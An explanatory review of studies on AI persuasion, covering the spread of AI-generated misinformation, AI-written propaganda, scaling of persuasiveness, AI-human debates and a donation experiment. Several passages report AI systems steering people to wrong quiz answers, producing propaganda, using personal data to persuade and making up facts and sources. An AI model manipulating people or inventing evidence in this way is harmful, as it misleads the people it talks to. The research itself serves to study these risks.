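Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify notes that mentioned AI-generated content, which gave them 6,024 AI posts. On average, these had 16.9% more reposts, 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more views than the other misleading posts.

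The researchers then used a regression model to adjust for differences such as topic, sentiment, type of media, month and the account's number of followers. After adjustment, AI content had about 16% more expected reposts (the coefficient was 0.148, and e^0.148 ≈ 1.16). The adjusted differences were 19% for likes and 12% for views.

The AI posts also seemed less believable. A language model rated 77% of them as low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. Human coders who checked a sample mostly agreed with its ratings. As in the surveys, less believable content did not necessarily spread less.

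The extra reposts may be due more to reach than to people's willingness to share. Before adjustment, AI posts had 40% more views but only 17% more reposts, so they had about 17% fewer reposts per view. After adjustment, the two increases were nearly equal, and AI posts had about 3% more reposts per view. Reposts also generate views, so these figures cannot show whether the extra views or the extra reposts came first.

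Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and videos, with notes up to January 2026. They called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies added up to more than those of 99% of posts that month, and then calculated:

virality share = AI's share of viral posts / AI's share of all posts

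The average virality share was 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos, where 1 means that AI posts go viral as often as expected from their share of all posts. AI-generated posts were about 16% of all image posts, so they made up roughly 25% of the viral ones.

But most of this engagement is likes, which outnumbered reposts by about seven to one in the dataset of Drolsbach and colleagues. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts attracted relatively more likes and fewer reposts and replies than real images and videos with misleading captions.

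Neither study shows that AI-written text spreads further than human-written text. Only about 760 of the 6,024 AI posts in the first study had no image, video or GIF attached, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. The second study covers only images and videos. The people who write notes can often spot a fake picture, but they may have no way of knowing that ChatGPT wrote a paragraph, so some AI-written posts are probably in the comparison group.

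Posts with notes are also a selected set, because users tend to write notes on posts that have already attracted attention. The selection also differs between human and AI note writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers had a language model write Community Notes. Videos made up 49% of the posts that only the model had annotated, compared with 26% of those that only people had annotated. Text-only posts made up 16% and 35%, respectively. Some posts also disappear before researchers can collect them, and about a fifth of the 3,800 human-annotated posts sampled in this study were no longer online.

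The accounts behind the AI posts also had fewer followers, averaging about 596,000 compared with 882,000 for the others. Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for this but could not adjust for everything that affects an account's reach, such as how active its followers are. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts also went about two hours longer before getting their first note, which gave them more time to spread uncorrected.

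### AI text on Reddit and Medium

Two studies of text used software to guess which posts an AI had written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million long comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They compared the votes for AI and human comments in the same community and month, wherever there were at least 50 of each. Votes differed consistently in 26 of the 102 comparisons, and AI comments did better in 25 of those.

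Votes measure approval, although they also affect how many people see a comment. The comparison did not account for topic or the author's popularity, and the AI comments were longer. Seven of the 26 differences came from a community for teenagers, in months from April 2022 to May 2023. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and the researchers found that the community's early "machine" comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. Some may have been bad human writing or the output of much simpler software.

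On Medium, a blogging platform, the difference was reversed. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that articles classified as AI-written had an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for those classified as human-written. But authors with fewer followers used AI more, so the articles classified as AI-written may have had fewer likes because fewer people saw them.

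## Attitude change from a single written message

Likes and reposts do not show whether anyone changed their mind, so researchers measure that with experiments like the smoking-ban study, in which people read a single argument, usually about 200 words long. On political issues, reading one argument typically moves average agreement by 2 to 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI-written arguments have mostly done about as well as human ones.

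An average shift of 4 points could mean that every reader moved by 4 points, or that one in five moved by 20 and the rest did not move.

### Messages by ordinary people

The smoking-ban study was the first of three experiments by Bai and colleagues, which had 4,829 participants in total. In the second, on banning assault weapons, support rose by 1.81 points among readers of AI messages and by 2.35 points among readers of messages by lay people. The third covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. AI messages raised support for these policies by 3.15 points on average, but the experiment had no human-written messages to compare them with.

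The comparison with people therefore rests on the first two experiments. On average, with more weight given to the more precise experiment, the AI messages were 0.3 points behind the human ones (95% confidence interval about −1.3 to 0.7). The true gap could still be 1 point, which is sizeable when the effect itself is 2 or 3 points.

The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive despite being quite different. Readers thought the AI messages came from writers who were better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages from writers who told more vivid stories. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 0.66% of the human messages but only 0.01% of the AI ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI messages may have persuaded people through facts and logic, and the human ones through originality, but they warn that their analysis cannot establish this.

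The researchers also tested whether people could improve the AI's results by choosing among its messages. For the smoking-ban study, 300 people each read five AI messages and picked the one they thought would be most persuasive. The chosen messages raised support by 5.04 points, compared with 3.62 for AI messages picked at random. Across both experiments, the gain from human selection was 0.94 points, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88).

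Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, published in 2024, covers many more topics, with 56 claims on issues where few people have fixed views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, three people wrote arguments of about 250 words each, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five versions of Claude, from the first three generations, wrote arguments for the same claims. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument, and most moved by one point or not at all.

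The human-written arguments scored highest, but Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model, did not score significantly lower. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last.

Each model's score is an average over four prompts, so it understates how persuasive the model could be with the best one. The most persuasive prompt overall allowed Claude to make up facts and sources.

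The control group is a weak point because it read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and its answers barely changed. Opinions on the ethics of space exploration could drift between the two ratings, and this control would not reveal it. But such drift should affect readers of human and AI arguments equally, so it would distort the size of each effect but not the comparison between them.

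### Real propaganda

In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3's articles persuaded slightly fewer readers than the original Russian and Iranian propaganda articles did. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of six topics. The researchers gave it a sentence or two from each original to set the topic and three unrelated propaganda articles to set the style.

A real propagandist would probably not publish everything the model produced, so Goldstein and colleagues also tested the effect of a little human help. They calculated the result without the two articles, out of 18, that failed to make the intended point. They also gave GPT-3 a better prompt, with corrected example articles and the main point stated in plain English.

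| What people read | Agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, only articles that made the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with a better prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 with a better prompt, best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The 52.7% in the last row is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic using the same survey answers that produced this figure, so their picks depended partly on luck. If readers were spread evenly over the 42 articles, about 390 people read each one, and picking the highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would add about 2 percentage points by chance. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so its figure doesn't have this bias.

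The better prompt also had the advantage of containing the exact statement that readers would later agree or disagree with, while the propagandists had been writing for their own purposes. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this unfairness by also asking readers about credibility and writing style, and GPT-3's text did at least as well as the originals on both. But the originals contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written.

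Agreement rose far more in this experiment than support did in the policy studies, probably because the articles made factual claims that were new to most readers, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. People accept an unfamiliar claim more easily than they change a long-held opinion on gun control.

*Generative propaganda* describes a survey experiment on articles from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site that began using AI tools while researchers were tracking it. Participants read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published much more with AI, but its articles were no less credible or persuasive. This supports Goldstein and colleagues' result, this time using articles that propagandists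 actually published, although people were still involved in producing them.

### Political consultants

Lay writers and careless propagandists are fairly easy for AI to match. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, instead compared GPT-4 with eight consultants from US political firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three heated issues. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, read messages by GPT-4, messages by the consultants, or no messages.

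The table shows how many points further GPT-4's messages moved readers than the consultants' messages did.

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | 6.3 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

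GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 points on the three positions associated with the American right and 0.8 points on the three associated with the left, where none of the differences was statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats.

The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so length gives no obvious sign of less effort. But the consultants may still have been worse at arguing for positions they opposed. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer test, and on those the AI and the consultants were about equally persuasive.

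Even there, the consultants worked in unusual conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that professionals often write in teams, may spend weeks on a campaign's messages, and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than texts of 8 to 12 sentences. There were also only three human messages per position, so one poor message would make up a third of them.

Readers' suspicions about the author are unlikely to explain the results. About 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages said an AI had written them, compared with 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages.

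### 24 models of different sizes

If GPT-3 and GPT-4 can match people, a larger model might be expected to beat them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested this with 24 models:

1. They took 22 freely available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and trained each one to follow instructions, using the same 10,000 examples. This prevented differences in that stage of training from distorting the comparison.
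2. They added two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Neither developer had disclosed its model's size, so the main analysis assumed 300 billion parameters.
3. Each model wrote three messages on each of 10 political issues, for a total of 720.
4. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on an issue after reading one AI message, one human message or nothing.

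A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, but there were only 10 human messages, one per issue. Researchers had written them for an earlier study, where the messages proved persuasive.

Larger models were more persuasive, following a logarithmic curve:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

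By this formula, doubling a model's size adds 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds 2.9 points, whether it grows from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Hackenburg and colleagues call this diminishing returns because each extra billion parameters adds less than the one before.

A logarithmic curve never levels off, however, so each tenfold increase in model size would add another 2.9 points. The case for a ceiling depends on other evidence, including comparisons between individual models. The formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, but neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion.

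The researchers then tried other curves. The best fit was an S-shaped curve that flattens out. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. With 30 trillion parameters, the gain would be 1.25 points. Under a power law, which keeps rising, the gain could be about 5 points.

The data only partly distinguish between these forecasts. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The S-shaped curve has a clearer lead on another measure of fit, the Akaike information criterion. That lead grows if the two commercial models had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested.

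The other argument for a ceiling is that larger models may have been more persuasive because they completed the task more reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side, and called the total "task completion". Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect. Of the features they examined, including length, readability and emotional language, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Once they adjusted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference.

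This suggests that larger models did better mainly because they were less likely to write nonsense or argue for the wrong side. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect task completion scores, so larger models could not improve in this way. But the measure cannot distinguish a decent argument from a brilliant one, so models with perfect scores could still have room to improve. The researchers also note that they did not plan this analysis in advance, and that task completion may simply correlate with some other ability they did not measure.

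*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) announced a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling". The later published version is more cautious. It says that "we may soon reach an effective ceiling", and limits this claim to single political messages by models that have no information about the reader and no special training in persuasion.

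### Stories

Stories can also change minds, and they may do it differently from arguments. Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "transportation." Absorbed readers tend to counterargue less, meaning they are less likely to look for objections as they read.

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, took human-written stories from earlier social science research and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions from the published descriptions. In three experiments, the AI stories were often about as persuasive as the human ones. Chu and Liu report that readers argued less with the AI story in two experiments and about equally with both stories in the third. Readers were less absorbed by the AI story in one experiment and about equally absorbed by both in the other two.

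Press coverage made the AI stories sound weaker than this. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) says the AI stories were not as good at transporting readers, but doesn't mention that this happened in only one of the three experiments. The evidence is also thin. More than 2,000 people took part, but ChatGPT wrote only three stories, according to *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, an article by the researchers in Discover Magazine.

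Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining short story, and gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the same 100 topics. Then 380 readers each read one of the 200 stories. Readers found the AI stories just as novel and entertaining as the students', but less absorbing. The researchers link this to ChatGPT's less frequent use of personal pronouns, which help readers see events from a character's point of view. GPT-3 also almost never used "I" in its policy messages.

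Appel and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their study cannot show whether less absorbing stories are less persuasive. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* has the same limitation because it measured readers' empathy rather than their attitudes. When researchers chose an existing story for each participant, human-written stories scored 4.01 and ChatGPT's scored 3.83. But when ChatGPT wrote a new story based on one the participant had told, it scored 4.30, compared with 3.96 for an existing human story. The human authors could not tailor their stories, so tailoring may explain this result more than AI does.

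Overall, AI stories seem to be about as persuasive as human ones, but only Chu and Liu's three stories were tested on this directly.

### Is there a ceiling for short messages?

AI and human messages were usually about equally persuasive, and Hölbling and colleagues also found insufficient evidence of an overall difference when they pooled studies. One explanation is that a 200-word message can change attitudes only so much, and any competent writer gets near that limit. Another is that the models of 2022 to 2024 happened to be about as persuasive as the people they were compared with, in which case better models should outperform people.

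Several attempts to make AI messages more persuasive had no clear effect, which supports the idea of a ceiling. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader using personal information were not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, or from letting people interact with the AI. In the consultant study, having GPT-4 write as a member of the reader's own party made its messages about 1 point more persuasive when they argued for a statement and about 1 point less persuasive when they argued against one, but neither difference was significant.

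The 24-model experiment itself provides the strongest evidence against a ceiling. The standard deviation of the persuasive effect was 3.42 points between messages but only 0.98 points between models, so the choice of message mattered more than the choice of model. A message one standard deviation above average would move opinion by about 9 points, compared with the average of 6, without being any longer.

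It is hard to tell which message will be the most persuasive. If effects follow a bell curve with this spread, always finding the best of five messages would add about 4 points. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, having people pick from five AI messages added only about 1 point, although those messages may have varied less. Models were no better at judging persuasiveness in 2024. Anthropic had them rate the arguments in its study, and their ratings did not correlate well with how far the arguments had moved people.

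No one had trained these models to be persuasive, either, and most of the prompts just asked for a convincing argument. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for messages like the ones they tested, but say it could be higher for a model trained specifically to persuade.

The models in these comparisons of written arguments are also old, the newest being GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) note that the 24-model experiment used old models too. They tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but in conversations. The 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than experts also used live exchanges. None of the studies covered here tests a 2026 model on a single written argument.

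Newer models may still be more persuasive, since each generation of Claude improved on the last in Anthropic's results. Those generations differ in their training as well as their size. The 24-model experiment held much of the training constant by design, so it provides little evidence about gains from better training.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a limit on how persuasive the average competent message can be than for a limit on short messages in general. The 2024 results suggest that a larger model given the same simple prompt would add perhaps a point. A model trained on data about which messages change people's minds might add several points, because some of the 720 messages in the experiment were already that persuasive.

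## Attitude change in conversation

The writer of a message has to guess what readers will object to. In a conversation, the persuader can wait for the objection and answer it, drop an argument that isn't working, and ask what the other person cares about. The other person also spends longer on the subject and usually reads more about it.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' "levers" experiments, GPT-4.5 gained even more from conversation than GPT-4o did. Its conversations moved opinion 3.60 points further than a 200-word message, an increase of 52%. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a 200-word message takes about one minute to read, so some of the gain could come from the extra material and time rather than from the exchange itself. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give readers a text as long as the conversation.

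AI has also shown a clearer advantage over people in conversation than in single messages. The size of the advantage depends on the task, the people and how much text each side can produce.

### GPT-4 in timed debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans take part in short online debates:

1. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
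2. Software matched each of them at random with another participant or with GPT-4, and chose one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.
3. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would have to argue.
4. Each side wrote an opening argument in four minutes, a rebuttal in three and a conclusion in three.
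5. Participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was an AI.

In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's personal details, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them.

The headline result is that personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debates between two people without personal data. It is easy to misread this as GPT-4 persuading 81% of people, or 81% more people than a human would. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An even chance has odds of 1, and raising those by 81.2% gives 1.812, which converts back to a probability like this:

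1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

A baseline probability of 50% would rise to about 64%. The table shows the other results converted in the same way, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (26.0 to 160.7) | 64% (56 to 72) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2 to 77.3) | 55% (46 to 64) |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2 to 23.0) | 46% (37 to 55) |

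The 64% also leaves out ties. Salvi and colleagues describe it as how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human when the two were not equally persuasive. Ties are common on a five-point scale. If half of all comparisons were ties, for example, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 32% of all comparisons and the human in 18%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9% of its range.

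The human baseline was weak. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move slightly away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. Putting a case into words can strengthen a person's belief in it, and people who only read a persuasive message don't do that. The human debaters also had only minutes to write, and often had to defend a position they didn't hold. Having to defend such a position may not have mattered much, since personalised GPT-4 still had a significant advantage over people who agreed with their assigned side.

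The finding the study became known for, that AI can exploit personal data, has not held up. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes this to a calculation error and gives a P value of 0.07. The estimated benefit of personal data is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. Personalised GPT-4 still beat the human baseline, while GPT-4 without personal data did not do so significantly.

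GPT-4 achieved this while writing less than its human opponents, as its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so any advantage it had did not come from writing more. About three in four participants recognised it as an AI, so the advantage did not come from passing as human either.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In February 2025, another group of researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a 10-question quiz with trivia, illusions and forecasts. The 1,242 American participants took the quiz alone, while chatting with Claude, or while chatting with a human persuader who had a financial incentive to succeed. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Forecasts had no answer yet, so the researchers used the recent trend in place of the right one. Participants had a reason to resist bad advice, because the most accurate won £10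 bonuses.

| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. With human persuaders, accuracy was 78% and 62%, respectively.

Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers partly because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway, which left fewer people to persuade toward it. When the researchers left out the easiest questions, the lead for right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant.

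Claude's overall lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about 1 point per question, which would leave 4 points by the tenth. Compliance fell when Claude argued for wrong answers but not when it argued for right ones, so people may have learned to distrust it after noticing a mistake.

The first version of this research, released in 2025, relied on the Claude experiment and concluded that AI was more persuasive than paid humans. The 2026 revision adds an experiment with DeepSeek v3 and says that the AI advantage depends on context. DeepSeek was more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers.

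Unlike GPT-4 in the debates, Claude wrote between five and six times as many words as the people it competed with. It sent 9,027 messages and they sent 3,538, and its messages were more than twice as long. The researchers attribute part of its advantage to confident words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", but the later experiments support a different explanation.

### Experienced debaters

The people in these two experiments were ordinary survey participants. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely available model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people read each debate without knowing who had written which side. They picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

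The model won 256 of 500 verdicts (51.2%) and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. The five verdicts on each debate are not independent, so the true win rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The ranking is even less certain, because each person debated the model only about five times and one or two bad debates could move a human several places.

Readers generally rated the model higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. They followed the argument as an audience, which tests debating skill more than the ability to change an opponent's mind. Both sides had the same number of turns. Under these conditions, a model released in 2024 was about as good as an experienced human.

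### Which arguments work best

In the "levers" experiments, each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. The simplest prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", a technique that relies on listening and sharing experiences. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simplest prompt. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the simplest prompt.

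Hackenburg and colleagues then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that the AI made in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across the eight strategies, claim density and persuasion had an average correlation of 0.76, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were so few strategies. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models whose developers had done the main training.

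Personal data, by contrast, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The result comes from tens of thousands of participants, so it is much stronger evidence on personalisation than the GPT-4 debates.

Training mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points. The researchers also had the AI write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

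When the AI made more claims, it also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The AI's persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

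Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that if information is what persuades, AI might surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information almost instantly. They did not test AI against people in this study.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The research covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

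The first three experiments measured attitude change. UK adults rated their agreement with one of 10 policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software then matched them live with a human persuader or an AI for a text conversation of 2 to 10 turns, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, they rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all had instructions to lead with information, the best strategy in the "levers" experiments.

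The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete with AI, and later brought one group back for coaching. The table shows effects in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
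| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners came from a separate competition among 1,154 online workers. The workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks and four rounds, and the most persuasive in each round advanced. Those who reached the main experiment moved people 2.5 points further than random laypeople did, so the tournament seems to have found more persuasive people.

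All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best, and the other groups had to use the same positions. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

Most of the persuaders had a strong financial incentive. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won £750, £500 and £250. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. The bonus averaged between £8 and £10.

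The researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than AI's average. These estimates pull extreme scores towards the group's average because individual results are noisy. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI at the nominal level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone. AI was also more persuasive on all 10 policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

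Dropout rates differed between groups in the first two experiments, which can bias a comparison. AI's advantage remained even under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

This is the most demanding human baseline in the field, but the setting was unfamiliar to the experts. Debaters usually speak to judges, and canvassers presumably work mostly by talking. Before the coaching, none of the debaters had received any feedback on how persuasive they were with this kind of audience, whereas the AI models used a strategy already tested on tens of thousands of people in the same kind of conversation.

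### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It showed them their old conversations and how far each had moved the other person's opinion. At any point in a conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

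After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its initial lead was 4.6 points in the analysis of the first experiment but 6.0 in one that combined both experiments, so any apparent progress depends on which estimate is used.

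The researchers also tested AI's throughput, or how much text it can produce in a given time. In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while AI averaged 294 words and began responding in less than a second. So in the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI limited to about 51 words and slowed to about 92 seconds per reply.

The delay was easy to program, but the models did not reliably obey a word limit. The researchers solved this by resetting the requested length each day:

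next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the length to match, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. For example, if E is 51 words and a model has averaged 63 over the first quarter of its conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75 = 47 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. This matches the average length, but an individual reply could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

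AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without limits. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two versions, so this is good causal evidence that limiting length and speed together makes AI less persuasive. It can't show which matters more, because both were limited at once.

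### Do more facts explain the advantage?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that throughput increases persuasion because an AI that writes more can include more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the number of claims.

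Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its argument strength and of participants' own learning by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants found the slowed AI more human.

The 89% figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a handful of group averages, and a straight line often fits a few averages well even when individual conversations vary enormously. Persuaders also weren't randomly assigned a number of claims, and the groups differed in many other ways. World-class debaters make more claims than laypeople, but they probably also choose better arguments, write more clearly and respond better to objections.

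The coached debaters are harder to explain on this account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive.

Between the slowed and the unrestricted AI, the number of claims tripled and the effect rose by 4.2 points. If multiplying the claims by the same factor always added the same number of points, going from 4.6 claims to 12 would add roughly 3.6 points. The observed difference was zero, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.6. This discrepancy also appears weakly in the researchers' own model. When the model included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.07).

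The debaters may have made better use of each claim, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses. Alternatively, persuasion may depend on the total amount of relevant text, including explanation and replies to objections, and claims may only be a convenient way to measure it. The GPT-4 debates and the quiz also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the amount of text. GPT-4 did about as well as its opponents while writing less, and DeepSeek's messages were more than three times as long as people's but gave it no advantage when it argued for right answers.

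Strong evidence shows that AI loses its lead over coached debaters when it has to write briefly and slowly. The evidence that facts explain this is weaker, although the "levers" experiments support it because the persuasion strategy was randomly assigned.

### Donations

Attitude change often fails to predict behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured whether people gave money. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

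In the November revision, AI's advantage over the canvassers was 14.7 pence of the £1. In the June version, it was 10.8 pence. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised donations by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. In the June analysis, AI increased both the number of people who donated and the average amount donors gave.

This result is stronger evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money. But the money was a bonus they had just received, the most they could lose was £1, and the test covered only one model, one charity and one canvassing firm. Cheung's donation experiment, by contrast, found no advantage for AI.

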